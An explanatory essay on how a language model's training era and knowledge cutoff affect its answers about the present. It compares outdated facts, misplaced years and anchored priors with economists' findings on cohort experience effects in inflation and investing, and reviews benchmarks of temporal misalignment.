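# How a language model's training era shapes its beliefs about the present world

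## What a training era is and how it can affect answers

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a large collection of writing, such as web pages, books, news and code. Most of this text comes from a period called the model's training era, or training window, which ends at the knowledge cutoff, the date the developer gives as the end of the training data. People then use the model for months or years and ask it about a world that has changed since the cutoff.

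A model misses much of what happens after its cutoff. Its training era may also affect how it interprets the present, but this is harder to establish. Someone who took out a first mortgage at 15% may consider every later rate low. Similarly, a model trained on text from years of low inflation might treat low inflation as normal, even after a user tells it that prices are rising fast. Or the model might just be out of date and adjust as soon as someone supplies the news. These two conditions can look alike from the outside for quite a while.

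### How a model comes to have an era

Training has two parts. The first, pretraining, is by far the larger. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, to make the word that came next slightly more probable. The procedure repeats this across more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. It doesn't mark statements as out of date. Articles on house prices from 2009 and 2023 change the same weights, and the kind of text that appears more often has more influence.

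A training era includes many years before the cutoff, and some appear in the training text much more than others. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) counts how often the word "In" is followed by each year in the training text of OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, makes that text public. The cutoff is December 2023, but the most frequent year was 2008 in the large web collection that OLMo 2 learns from first, and 2010 in the smaller, curated collection that follows. These are the years that sentences mention, which may differ from when they were written, because people keep writing about a year long after it is over. Still, the count suggests that the training era goes back much further than the last year or two before the cutoff, and the newest years probably always have the least coverage.

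In post-training, the second stage, developers tune the model on example conversations and on feedback about its replies until it behaves as an assistant. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, gives this outline for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and lists public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text written by other models) among the model's training data. Synthetic text makes a model's era slightly harder to define, because a document generated in 2026 by a model with a 2025 cutoff could carry the older model's picture of the world into the newer one.

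After that the weights stay as they are. Developers could in principle keep training a model on fresh text, but major updates are rare. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the fact that further training of a large model is often impractical and risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which new material damages what the model had already learned. To get newer knowledge into the weights, developers usually release another model.

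Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model that Anthropic offers to all users in December 2026, has a training cutoff of June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9, 2026, and the company will retire the model no sooner than November 9, 2027, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The gap that matters for an answer runs from the cutoff to the date of use, the day on which somebody asks the question. On December 5, 2026, that gap is about five months. By the earliest possible retirement date, it will be more than sixteen months.

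Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes an older model, with a knowledge cutoff of January 2026 and a release that June, which will stay available until at least June 2027. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page that compares several models, gives a cutoff of February 2025 for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which was still active in early December 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026. The oldest and newest of the cutoffs given so far are sixteen months apart, so a person who puts the same question to several models on one afternoon is consulting models from several training eras.

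Even a single model can have more than one cutoff date. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of Haiku 4.5's training data, five months later than the cutoff in the comparison table. Both dates can be right, because a model may be trained on some text from the final months but not enough to answer reliably about them. Researchers call the date up to which a model reliably knows a subject its effective cutoff.

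### Missing facts, the wrong year and an old idea of normal

A model can go wrong in three different ways when it answers a question asked after its training era, and people often confuse them. One example illustrates all three. Suppose a borrower asks, "Is a 5% mortgage rate high?" Lenders charged about 3% through nearly all of the model's training era and charge about 7% on the day of the question (the figures are invented). The model should tell the borrower that 5% is a very good offer.

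The simplest failure is a missing fact. If rates rose to 7% after the cutoff, the model still compares 5% with the 3% in its training data and answers that the rate is high. Questions about who holds an office fail in the same way after an election. Pęzik and colleagues measured such gaps with 1,713 questions about news events, spread over about five years, that nobody could have answered reliably before the events took place. Models differ considerably in how they handle questions beyond their knowledge. xAI's Grok 4 declined 6.5% of the questions about the period its training data covered well and 77% of those about the period after the data ended. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the questions past the point where its knowledge dropped off, and its answers there were mostly wrong, with an average score of 0.19 out of 2. The standard remedy is retrieval, in which software runs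 a search when the question arrives and gives the model the documents it finds. However, the model may fail to recognize that a question depends on the date, or the search may return only part of the information needed.

If rates had instead risen a year before the cutoff, the training text would include the 7% figure, but the 3% figure would appear far more often. A model that assumes the present is some year before the rise will answer 3%, which was correct then but is now out of date. In this case, the borrower ought to be able to get the right answer by stating the year, without supplying any figures.

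The year a model treats as the present depends on how it is measured. Van Adrichem and colleagues used two methods. In the first, they gave models an opening such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". They moved the year forward until the past tense was no longer more probable, and that year is the associative current year. In the second, they prompted the model to name the current year in ten different wordings and averaged the replies to get the declarative current year. For the smallest OLMo 2 model at the end of pretraining, the first method gave 2023, in line with the cutoff, while the second gave 2011, with replies varying by about fifteen years either way. The declarative year reached 2023 only after the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example conversations. The most frequent year in those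 examples was also 2023. The associative year thus comes from the grammar of the pretraining text and the declarative year from post-training.

This result is slightly odd, because so much of that text concerns 2008 and 2010, yet the verb tenses implied a present near the end of the data. A model's "now" can differ from the period most of its text covers, which is a reason to treat its sense of the date separately from its sense of what is normal.

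Models can also give the wrong date for their own training cutoff. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok 4 for its cutoff, it gave November 2023, a year earlier than the date xAI declares. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, while OpenAI's own date is July 2024. A model that places its cutoff too early might also place the present too early.

The third effect is on the model's prior, which is what it expects about a case before it sees any evidence. This time, the borrower's prompt includes today's date and the 7% average. The model repeats both correctly, but then calls 5% a bit high by normal standards, or advises the borrower to wait because rates should soon return to around 3%. Its idea of a normal mortgage rate still comes from the training era. The same could happen with inflation or house prices.

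Anthropic's instructions to its own models help show why this last effect is separate from the other two. Anthropic's *System Prompts* collects the text that the company places before every conversation in its Claude apps. In the April 2026 version for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells the model to answer as a highly informed person from January 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date, which the software fills in. On matters such as who holds elected office, the model should give its latest information and acknowledge that it may be outdated. This is a sensible way to handle missing facts and the wrong year, but a highly informed person from January 2026 who learned that it was now December would still have January's idea of an ordinary mortgage rate.

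The third effect, an anchored prior, is not always a mistake. "High" can mean high compared with what other lenders offer this week or with the last fifty years, and a model that uses the second sense is not necessarily wrong. It can also be reasonable to expect an unusual rate to move back towards its long-run level, since rates sometimes do. An anchored prior becomes an error only when the model gives its training era more weight than the whole record, including recent facts, can justify. Asking for a number tests for this error better than asking for an adjective.

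The cause of an outdated answer is seldom clear from the answer itself. While testing Meta's Llama 3.1, Pęzik and colleagues asked indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood need any intervention. The model relied on older American workplace standards, which set higher, less protective thresholds, and didn't mention that its knowledge might be out of date. The European Union had adopted 15 micrograms as its limit in February 2024. According to the benchmark, Llama 3.1's knowledge probably ends in October 2023, so the model probably didn't know about the new rule. But a model could give the same answer if it had learned the rule but assumed the year was 2022, or if its prompt included both the date and the rule but it still relied on the decades of older thresholds it had learned in training. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would have to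 ask again with the date and the 2024 rule in the prompt.

### Two explanations and what each predicts

On the first explanation, the training era works like a formative experience. The model has been trained on a vast number of passages in which a 3% mortgage is unremarkable, so one line in a prompt has little influence by comparison. People seem to give the economic conditions of their own lifetime more weight than the rest of the historical record, which economists call an experience effect. If models are similar, they should underweight new facts even when those facts are in the prompt, and their answers should lean towards the conditions of their training era.

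The second explanation, which requires fewer assumptions, is that the model makes odd judgments because it lacks recent information or assigns it to the wrong time. Its training text covers many periods, including years of high rates and years of low ones, and it can answer for any of them once it is clear which period the question concerns. If so, supplying the right date and facts should correct the judgments.

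The predictions differ most clearly when two models are compared. Suppose one learned mainly from text written when mortgage rates were 3%, the other mainly from text written when they were 7%, and both must forecast the average rate two years from now. With no further information, they answer 4% and 7%. Both then receive the same date and the same thorough account of the current market. If they now agree on roughly 6%, they originally disagreed because they lacked this information. If they answer 5% and 6.5%, each still skewed towards its own era's rate, the result gives some support to the formative explanation. The test doesn't require knowing the true future rate.

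This comparison needs a thorough account of the market, because even an ideal reasoner would keep some of its prior after seeing a single figure. A model may also neglect documents in its prompt for reasons unrelated to its era, so a remaining gap supports the formative explanation only if the answers lean towards the conditions of the training period. Two models from different eras usually differ in size and post-training too. The answers could easily fall between the two predictions, with facts and dates closing most of the gap, and the useful measurement would then be the size of what remains. Both predictions can be compared with evidence from models trained on single eras, forecasts past the cutoff, and experiments with stated dates, simulated pasts and search results.

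## The case that models resemble human cohorts

The idea that a training era might act as a formative experience comes from research on households. People of different ages in the same country who follow the same news still disagree about the economy, and part of their disagreement matches differences in what they have lived through. Economists call people born in the same year or few years a cohort. If the formative explanation is right, two models with different training eras should differ roughly as two cohorts do. How plausible this is depends on what economists have found about people, and they have found a more gradual effect than the popular picture of a generation scarred by one bad decade.

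### Lifetime returns and the willingness to invest

People who grew up in the Great Depression have a reputation for avoiding the stock market. In *Depression Babies* (2011), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel tested whether that reputation is accurate and whether less dramatic economic histories also affect investing. They used data from 1960 to 2007 from the Survey of Consumer Finances, a recurring American survey of what households own. Each wave covers different households, so Malmendier and Nagel compared age groups instead of following families over time.

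In a short summary of *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel describe four measures of risk-taking: what people say about their willingness to take financial risks, whether they own any stocks, whether they own long-term bonds, and how much of their liquid assets they keep in stocks. For each household they took the yearly return on American stocks and government bonds, after inflation, for every year since the head of the household was born. They then combined those returns into a weighted average, the household's experienced return. The return k years ago gets the weight

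(age − k)^λ / [(age − 1)^λ + (age − 2)^λ + … + 1^λ]

The denominator only makes the weights add up to one. The number λ (lambda) determines how the weight is spread over a person's life. If λ is zero, every year since birth counts equally. A positive λ puts more weight on recent years, and a negative λ puts more on early childhood. Years before birth get no weight. Malmendier and Nagel estimated λ by finding the value that best fitted the households' behaviour, which was between 1.1 and 1.9 depending on the specification. At 1.5, a 50-year-old gives last year's return about 2.7 times the weight of the return from 25 years ago.

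An example with invented figures shows how much the weights matter, for inflation as well as for returns. Suppose inflation over five years, newest first, was 8%, 8%, 2%, 2% and 2%. With λ at 1, the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the weighted average is 84/15, or 5.6%. Equal weights give 4.4%. If the weights are reversed, so that the oldest year counts most, the average drops to 3.2%. Malmendier and Nagel's estimates imply that people don't weight the past this way, but training on text with little from recent years might produce such weights.

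Households with higher experienced stock returns said they were more willing to take risks. They were also more likely to own stocks and, if they did, held more of them. Households with lower experienced returns were more pessimistic about future returns. Malmendier and Nagel use the crash of 2008 to show the size of the effect. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about 36% that year after inflation, compared with an average gain of 8.2% a year since 1871. Compared with an average year, the crash lowered the experienced return of a 30-year-old by about 3 percentage points and that of a 60-year-old by about 1.5. They estimate that this would reduce the share of 30-year-olds who own stocks by about 6 percentage points, from about 20%, and the share of 60-year-olds by about 3. These figures are predictions from a fitted equation that holds everything else constant, not observed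 changes in ownership.

The effect also fades. For someone aged 30 in 2009, the 2008 return makes up about 6.7% of their experienced return, roughly double what equal weights would give it. Its weight falls to 3.8% ten years later and to 1.7% twenty years after that. "Formative" is therefore a slightly misleading word for the human finding, because the estimates give the last few years more weight than youth, although events from decades ago keep some influence.

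Malmendier and Nagel controlled for wealth and income, since people who lived through good markets may take more risks simply because they are richer. They also found that past returns on stocks or bonds predict holding of that asset but not the other, whereas extra wealth should have raised both.

The main weakness of *Depression Babies* as evidence about language models is that most of its outcomes do not separate beliefs from preferences. Someone who avoids stocks after a crash might expect low returns, or might expect ordinary returns but have become less willing to take risks. A language model has no savings to lose, so only the first explanation obviously applies to it.

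### Inflation expectations of the young and the old

Malmendier and Nagel (2016), in *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, avoided this problem by studying stated forecasts. They used 57 years of answers to the Michigan Survey of Consumers, in which interviewers ask Americans how much they think prices will change over the next year. They averaged the answers of people aged 25 to 74 by birth year and compared the averages with what a simple forecaster of the same age would predict. A draft of the article describes the method in full (Malmendier and Nagel, 2012).

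This imaginary forecaster keeps estimates of two things, the average rate of inflation and its persistence, meaning how long inflation tends to stay high or low once it has moved. Each quarter, the forecaster compares actual inflation with the forecast and corrects both estimates in proportion to the surprise. The size of the correction depends on a number called the gain, and Malmendier and Nagel let it depend on age:

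gain = θ / (t − s)

Here t is the current quarter and s is the quarter of birth, so t − s is the person's age in quarters. The constant θ (theta) is the same for everyone, and they estimate it at 3.044. The gain is about 2.5% at age 30 (120 quarters) and about 1.3% at age 60. Young people therefore update faster, just as one bad exam changes a student's average more after four exams than after forty. If θ were 1, the forecaster would weight all quarters since birth equally. At about 3, recent quarters count for more, and the first dozen years of a 50-year-old's life hardly count. These weights are close to those in *Depression Babies*, although the data came from another survey and concerned inflation instead of investments.

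In Malmendier and Nagel's equation, a person's inflation forecast combines a forecast based on their lifetime experience with a component that everyone shares, which could be the opinion of professional forecasters or the full historical record. They estimated the weight on experience at 0.672, so two people whose experience-based forecasts differ by one percentage point will report forecasts about two thirds of a point apart. Around 1980, the gap between age groups reached almost 3 points. People under 40 expected more inflation because the 1970s dominated their experience, while people over 60 also remembered the lower inflation of the 1950s and 1960s.

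The relationship has held up fairly well on newer data. *Leaning against inflation experiences* (Nagel, 2024) extended the test to 2023. In the data from 2010 on, which the original study did not use, a one-point difference in experience-based forecasts was associated with a 0.48-point difference in stated expectations, which is weaker than before but still large. The age groups also switched order, as expected from their experiences. After 2010 the old expected more inflation than the young, since only they remembered the 1970s. At the end of the data, after several quarters of high inflation, the young again expected more.

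*Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) examines the inflation surge of 2021 using a different survey, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Before 2020, people over 60 expected about half a point more inflation than people under 40. In February 2021, before any large surprise in the official figures, the typical forecast was 4.0% among the older group and 3.0% among the younger. The gap peaked at nearly 2 points by the middle of the year and had essentially closed by 2024. The older group's forecasts were more accurate, as inflation averaged almost 7% in 2021.

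Older people revised their forecasts faster in early 2021, even though the gain formula has younger people adjusting their estimates more. The two groups' different views of how long inflation persists probably explain this. Malmendier and Nagel estimate that by 2009 young people saw almost no persistence in inflation, because they had known little except brief departures from a low rate. Older people still expected a rise to last. When inflation rises, an older person can therefore adjust the underlying estimates less than a younger person but raise the forecast more. If so, people's past experience affects how they interpret new figures as well as their initial forecasts.

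Stevanović goes further and argues that young people's experience made them resist the signs of inflation, and that they did not merely lack information about it. This is close to the difference between an anchored prior and a missing fact. But the survey answers can't settle which explanation is right, because they don't show which respondents had seen the latest price figures. Younger people may just have paid less attention to them.

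*Aggregate Implications of Heterogeneous Inflation Expectations* (Pedemonte, Toma and Verdugo, 2025) complicates the account of how people update. It confirms that past inflation pulls consumers' expectations towards it, but after controlling for each cohort's own inflation history, it finds no significant differences in how cohorts update on current information. If so, two cohorts with different expectations would revise them by about the same amount in response to the same news, and most of the gap between them would remain.

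### Age, period and cohort

Age groups may differ for reasons other than the returns they have experienced. Older people may avoid stocks because they are close to retirement (an age effect). Everyone may avoid stocks in a bad year (a period effect). People born in the 1920s may share habits from school or family that have nothing to do with returns (a cohort effect). Statisticians struggle to separate these effects because birth year equals survey year minus age, so 60-year-olds interviewed in 1995 all have the same birth year. If an equation includes a separate effect for every age, survey year and birth year, many combinations of effects will fit the data equally well.

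Malmendier and Nagel reply that they use one measured quantity, the experienced return, instead of estimating a free effect for each cohort. Under their hypothesis, this return must push behaviour in a particular direction. In the 1960s, older Americans had lived through the Depression and had a worse average return than the young. By the early 1980s, after a poor decade for stocks, the young had the worse average. If only age mattered, or only the year, the difference in stock ownership between old and young would have stayed the same. Instead, it followed the difference in experienced returns. Because those returns also vary within a cohort over time, Malmendier and Nagel could add a separate control for almost every birth year.

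This is good evidence against the idea that some fixed trait of old people, or of people born in a certain decade, explains the results. It does less to rule out causes that change over time and affect age groups differently. For example, if workplace pensions had brought young people into the stock market during a boom, the young would have had good experienced returns and high stock ownership in the same years, without one causing the other. For inflation, Malmendier and Nagel tested one such explanation, that the old and the young buy different things and so face different price rises. Their results barely changed when they controlled for a separate price index for the elderly and, in another test, for petrol prices.

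Experiments avoid the problem, since birth year does not determine who sees a crash. In *Does Experiencing a Crash Make All the Difference?* (2018), Safford, Sundali and Guerrero found that subjects who went through a great crash during the experiment held on average 6% less of their assets in stocks than those who did not. An experimental crash is a weak substitute for living through the 1930s, and this study can't show that the effect lasts for decades. But its result makes it harder to attribute the household results to age or birth year alone.

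### From a lifetime to a training era

The strongest reason to apply the idea to language models is that they learn in a similar way. The forecaster in the inflation study predicts next quarter's inflation, compares the prediction with what happened, and corrects a few stored numbers in proportion to the error. During pretraining, a language model does much the same with billions of stored numbers, but it predicts the next word, and a setting called the learning rate takes the place of the gain. For both, the most frequent examples shape expectations most, whether or not they resemble the present.

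Stevanović shows how this can go wrong in a statistical model that has no psychology. He fitted a standard forecasting equation to monthly American inflation from 1960 to 2020 and used it to forecast 2021. It predicted about 3.5%, roughly half the actual rate. Most of the months in the sample belong to the long calm that began in the 1980s, and an estimate from mixed data falls close to the value for the period that supplies most of the data. The same equation came much closer when he fitted it only to data from 1973 to 1980. When he kept the original equation and added the errors that such an equation would have made in 1978, the forecast for 2021 averaged 6.83%, against an actual 6.93%. The near-perfect match owes something to the choice of reference year. Still, the exercise shows that changing the mix of years, without changing the equation, can account for most of a large error.

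An obvious objection to the comparison is that a language model has only read about events, whereas the human research finds that living through an event has an effect that reading about it does not. In *Stefan Nagel* (2011), an article from Stanford's business school, where he then taught, Nagel contrasts his findings with the conventional assumption that it makes no difference whether someone lived through the Depression or "just read about it". On a strict view, then, a model can't have the experience effect at all.

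But the economists assigned each household the national stock return or inflation rate for every year since birth instead of measuring personal experience, so a person who never owned a share has the same experienced return as a stockbroker of the same age. Some of this "experience" must have reached people through newspapers and conversation, which is closer to what a model learns from. Stevanović also describes a laboratory experiment by Salle and colleagues (2025) in which a simulated history of inflation durably changed participants' beliefs, even though they lost no savings to it.

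Knowing the historical record doesn't seem to protect people from the effect. *The Making of Hawks and Doves* (Malmendier, Nagel and Yan, 2017) applied the inflation formula to every member since 1951 of the committee that sets American interest rates. Members know about the 1930s and the 1970s whatever their age, yet the paper found that inflation over their own lifetimes helped predict their votes, their inflation forecasts and how tough on inflation their speeches sounded. Training on a wide range of text might not protect a model either.

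Malmendier has since linked experience effects to brain research, which shows that experience and learning alter the strength of connections between neurons. Training also alters the strength of connections in an artificial network, but this similarity can't show that a model gives its training era too much weight, because any lasting memory requires a physical change, even the memory of a fact from a book.

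A model might also pick up the human effect second-hand, from the people who wrote most of its training text. If writers in the 2010s thought low inflation was normal because they had known little else, their articles would contain that assumption, and a model trained on those articles could reproduce it. This seems the most natural way for a cohort's outlook to get into a model, but it would make the model resemble the people who wrote its text more than a person of any particular age.

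Evidence from Germany counts against the comparison between models and human cohorts. *About depression babies and red diaper babies* (Cordes and Dierkes, 2017) found that economic growth over a lifetime predicts stock ownership among people who grew up in West Germany, but not among those who grew up in communist East Germany and first experienced a market economy after reunification. Growth apparently shapes investors only if they live in an economy where growth and investing are connected. If the effect depends that much on a person's circumstances, a model's exposure to text about growth may be a poor substitute for living through it.

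Two further differences seem more serious than the lack of lived experience. The imaginary forecaster holds one estimate of average inflation at a time and ignores the years before birth. A language model can learn separate expectations for the 1930s and the 2010s, and can continue a sentence about Germany in 1923 with ruinous inflation and one about Switzerland in 2015 with none. A skew toward certain years in the training data matters only if the model relies on the overall mix of years when somebody asks about the present.

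The other difference is that a model doesn't learn between updates. A person's gain shrinks over the years but never reaches zero, which is why young Americans had caught up with their elders by 2024. A model with fixed weights has a gain of zero in the formula, so news in one prompt has no effect on the next conversation. This could make an anchored prior harder to change in a model than in a person. However, the developer can replace the model with a new one, whereas a cohort can't replace its past experience.

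Models may also differ from people in which years they weight most. People give recent years extra weight, so the cohort in the worked example expects about 5.6%. A model trained on text with little about recent years would give a figure closer to 3.2%. The analogy would then hold for the distorting effect of uneven weights, but not for which years get the most weight. The two explanations would also be hard to tell apart, because such a model also lacks recent information.

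Stevanović explicitly treats a lifetime and an estimation sample as two versions of the same thing, and extends the argument to language models. But his experiment gives the same models different personas instead of comparing models with different cutoffs, so the training text is the same throughout and can't explain any difference between the answers.

A direct test would face a version of the age-period-cohort problem, because the date of a question equals the model's cutoff plus the time since the cutoff. A tester can fix the date by asking every model on the same day, but models with later cutoffs also tend to be more capable. Malmendier and Nagel's reply suggests asking about something that rose and then fell. American inflation was low in 2020, high in 2022 and much lower again by 2024. If the training era shapes expectations, a model with a cutoff at the end of 2022 should forecast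 higher inflation than models with cutoffs at the end of 2020 and 2024, given identical information about the present. There is no reason to expect steady improvement between model generations to produce that pattern.

Even then the difference might be small. The research on people compares groups born decades apart, while the oldest and newest training cutoffs among current Anthropic and OpenAI models are sixteen months apart. By the inflation formula, the latest five quarters make up about 6% of a 60-year-old's estimate of average inflation. If inflation in those quarters ran 5 points above what the person expected, the estimate would rise by about 0.3 points. A language model doesn't follow this formula, but its training text also covers many years, and sixteen months more of it may not change much. A tester would need models whose training text ends decades apart to get a gap as wide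 as the one between a 35-year-old and a 65-year-old.

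## The case that models lack or misplace recent information

Research on language models offers a simpler explanation for outdated answers than the one drawn from households. A model learns from text from one period, and people use it in another. This mismatch, called temporal misalignment, causes errors whether or not the model has anything like an outlook.

### Errors after the training period

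In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues at DeepMind measured how quickly a model goes out of date. They trained one small model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. They then tested how well both models predicted articles from those two years. Some months' articles are harder to predict than others, so they used the second model as a baseline for how hard each month is for an up-to-date model.

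The models were compared by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses among at each step, so lower is better. On the largest news collection, the up-to-date model scored 18.4 and the outdated one 21.3, which is 16% worse. The gap was 6% on a smaller news collection and 8% on summaries of scientific papers, and on all three it grew as the articles got newer. The 16% gap is partly a result of the study's design, because over a third of the up-to-date model's training text for that collection came from the two test years, compared with 6% for the smaller news collection.

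The outdated model's performance fell fastest on names and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. It had particular trouble with words that had only recently become common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. Perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article and 76 the second time, as long as the first use was still in the model's context. The model's weights hadn't changed between the two uses. It copied the word from earlier in the article, which made up for a gap in the training data.

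Lazaridou and colleagues found the same contrast with questions. When they asked models 438 questions about who held which government post in 2019, accuracy dropped substantially as the training text ended earlier. But when they gave models news articles from 2009 along with 10,000 questions about them, a model trained through 2008 did exactly as well as one trained through 2009. This fits the idea that outdated models only lack information, but the test was easy because the answers were phrases in the articles.

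A model 60% larger made better predictions overall but went out of date just as fast. A model that kept training on new articles as they arrived went out of date more slowly but forgot older material.

The harm this does depends heavily on the task, as Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) found in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*. They tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for eight tasks, using labelled examples from different years while keeping the test examples the same. A five-year gap between the tuning and test examples could lower the score by 40 points out of 100 when the model had to tell Democratic politicians' tweets from Republican ones, but lowered it by only about one point when the model had to predict the star rating of a restaurant review.

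Extra pretraining on recent tweets did little to help a model tuned on older ones. After tuning on labelled tweets from 2015, the model scored 48.4 on tweets from 2020. Extra pretraining on unlabelled 2020 tweets before the tuning raised this only to 50.8, whereas tuning on labelled 2020 tweets gave 78.0. Extra pretraining did help on a task using scientific papers, but papers from before 2000 helped almost as much as papers from 2010 to 2016, so the gain seems to have come from the subject matter and hardly at all from the date.

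The result for tweets doesn't quite fit the view that models only lack facts. In 2015 the data contained more than two Republican tweets for every Democratic one, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A classifier tuned on 2015 tweets may have kept the old ratio as its starting assumption, which would be an example of an anchored prior. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate the effect of the changing ratio from the effect of changes in language. They also didn't give the classifier the new ratio, so the experiment can't show whether it would have adjusted.

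Much stronger models still have the basic problem. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested two of them on 115 questions about German laws that changed after November 1, 2024, later than either model's training data. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid, but before January 2025 it would have needed a handwritten signature. Without documents to consult, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so guessing would do about as well. Neither model gave fully correct legal reasoning for any question, and GPT-5.1 never declined to answer, although the instructions allowed it.

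### Answering from an earlier year

A model sometimes gives an outdated answer even when it has also learned the new one, so missing facts can't explain every outdated answer. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) studied this with 20,148 questions built from Wikipedia tables. None of the questions mentions a date, and each has at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023, depending on the year. An example would be a question about who won a yearly competition. The researchers checked 200 of the questions by hand and found that 92.5% were sound.

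To find the year a model answers from, the researchers compared its answers with the correct answers for each year from 2000 to 2023. They scored each comparison using F1, which measures how much the words of two answers overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model's answers best fit the year with the highest average score.

For the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, that year was 2019, although its training data ran to September 2022. The model scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022, but 55.9 when each of its answers was compared with whichever year suited it best. Giving every answer 24 chances to match inflates the second score somewhat, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many of the answers were out of date rather than made up. The OLMo 2 model described earlier used verb tenses that placed the present close to its cutoff, so the year implied by a model's grammar may be later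 than the year its facts come from.

Zhao and colleagues then tried to make Llama 2 answer as of 2022 by fine-tuning it. They picked the 5,000 questions on which the best of the model's ten attempts came closest to the 2022 answer, so that tuning would bring out knowledge it already had. The training examples paired each question with its 2022 answer and gave no date. On 9,000 other questions, taken from different Wikipedia pages, the score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.9, a gain of 62%. A prompt with the words "as of year 2022" and five sample answers did nearly as well, at 27.4, without changing any weights.

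The researchers also checked whether the model had merely learned the question format. Tuning it on the same kind of questions, with answers from random years, did not move it towards recent years. Tuning it on an older set of questions moved it towards 2017, possibly because much of that set's information came from around then. Standard post-training didn't help either. A version of Llama 2 tuned on ordinary example conversations scored 16.2 for 2022, slightly below the original.

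This is good evidence that models misplace facts. A few thousand undated examples, or a few words in a prompt, can change the year a model answers from, so the training era's influence on factual answers must be fairly easy to shift. The shift can also go backwards, as when tuning a model to 2010 made its score for that year 2.8 times as high.

However, even after tuning aimed at 2022, the model scored only 27.9 out of 100 on that year's answers. It did better when the researchers tuned it to 2010, 2015 or 2019 and scored it against those years' answers. They suggest that the most recent facts appeared too rarely in the training text. For many of the 2022 questions, the model may not have learned the answer, or may have learned it too weakly to recall.

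### Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

Models lack or misplace recent information partly because of how developers collect text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source, such as Wikipedia, that a model fits best. Each source has its own effective cutoff. To estimate Wikipedia's, they saved monthly copies of 5,000 of its most frequently edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the opening of each copy and averaged the results by month, leaving out the most extreme values. The month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff. The method needs access to the model's word probabilities but not to its training data.

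Three early open models had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the same date as the Wikipedia copy in their training data. RedPajama, a later open model, had an effective cutoff in the middle of 2019, even though its developer included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Over 80% of the Wikipedia pages in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and each new release of the archive contains many old pages. Developers' software for deleting duplicates also misses copies that differ slightly, such as two versions of a page with different citation numbers.

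The early models learned from a collection that deliberately included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When developers trained one of those models on the same collection with duplicates removed, its effective cutoff moved to an earlier year. This comparison comes close to an experiment because the only change was how often the newest version appeared.

The early models showed no such lag on *New York Times* articles. Their perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when their web data ended. Publishers seldom rewrite old articles, whereas a Wikipedia page exists in dozens of competing versions. If this pattern holds more widely, a model's knowledge should be most out of date on subjects where old text stays in circulation after new text replaces it, such as tax rules or medical advice.

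Training data would contain less about recent months even if developers collected the web perfectly, because people keep writing about a year long after it ends. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) reports signs of this in American economic data. The three Federal Reserve Board economists asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 for past quarterly figures on economic growth, inflation, industrial production and unemployment, and averaged ten replies for each figure. The errors grew as the quarters approached the model's April 2024 cutoff. Their explanation is that "We haven't written everything about 2023 yet", but they warn that the sample is small because only a few quarters lie that close to the cutoff.

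The model was also less accurate about the distant past, so it was most accurate about a period that ended some time before its cutoff. Crane and colleagues also found that models blend the figures for neighbouring periods. This could make a lack of information look like an outdated idea of what is normal. If inflation had jumped in the last quarters before the cutoff, a model that blended those quarters with earlier ones would give a rate that was too low, and someone who saw only that answer might conclude that the model was defaulting to the calmer years.

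*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well models recall scholarly references and found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as models get larger and as a topic appears more often in the training data. At the bottom of the curve, models make up references that look right. Size and frequency together account for about 60% of the variation among 16 models. If news events follow the same curve, a larger model should need fewer articles to learn an event and therefore have usable knowledge closer to its cutoff.

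The benchmark of news questions by Pęzik and colleagues allows a rough check of whether a model's size affects how recent its knowledge is. A statistical procedure finds the dates at which a model's average score drops, without assuming a set number of drops. Google gives August 2024 as the cutoff for both sizes of Gemma 3, but the smaller model's score dropped in January 2024 and the larger one's last drop came in May. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models have a stated cutoff of July 2024, but the smaller one's score dropped in July 2023 and the larger one's in September. In Meta's Llama 3.1, the smaller model's drop came about six months before the larger one's last drop. These are only three pairs, and a drop is harder to date when a model scores poorly throughout. However, Cheng and colleagues found that size made no difference to which month's version of Wikipedia a model fitted best. Size may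 affect how many recent facts a model can recall without affecting which version of a text it has learned most strongly.

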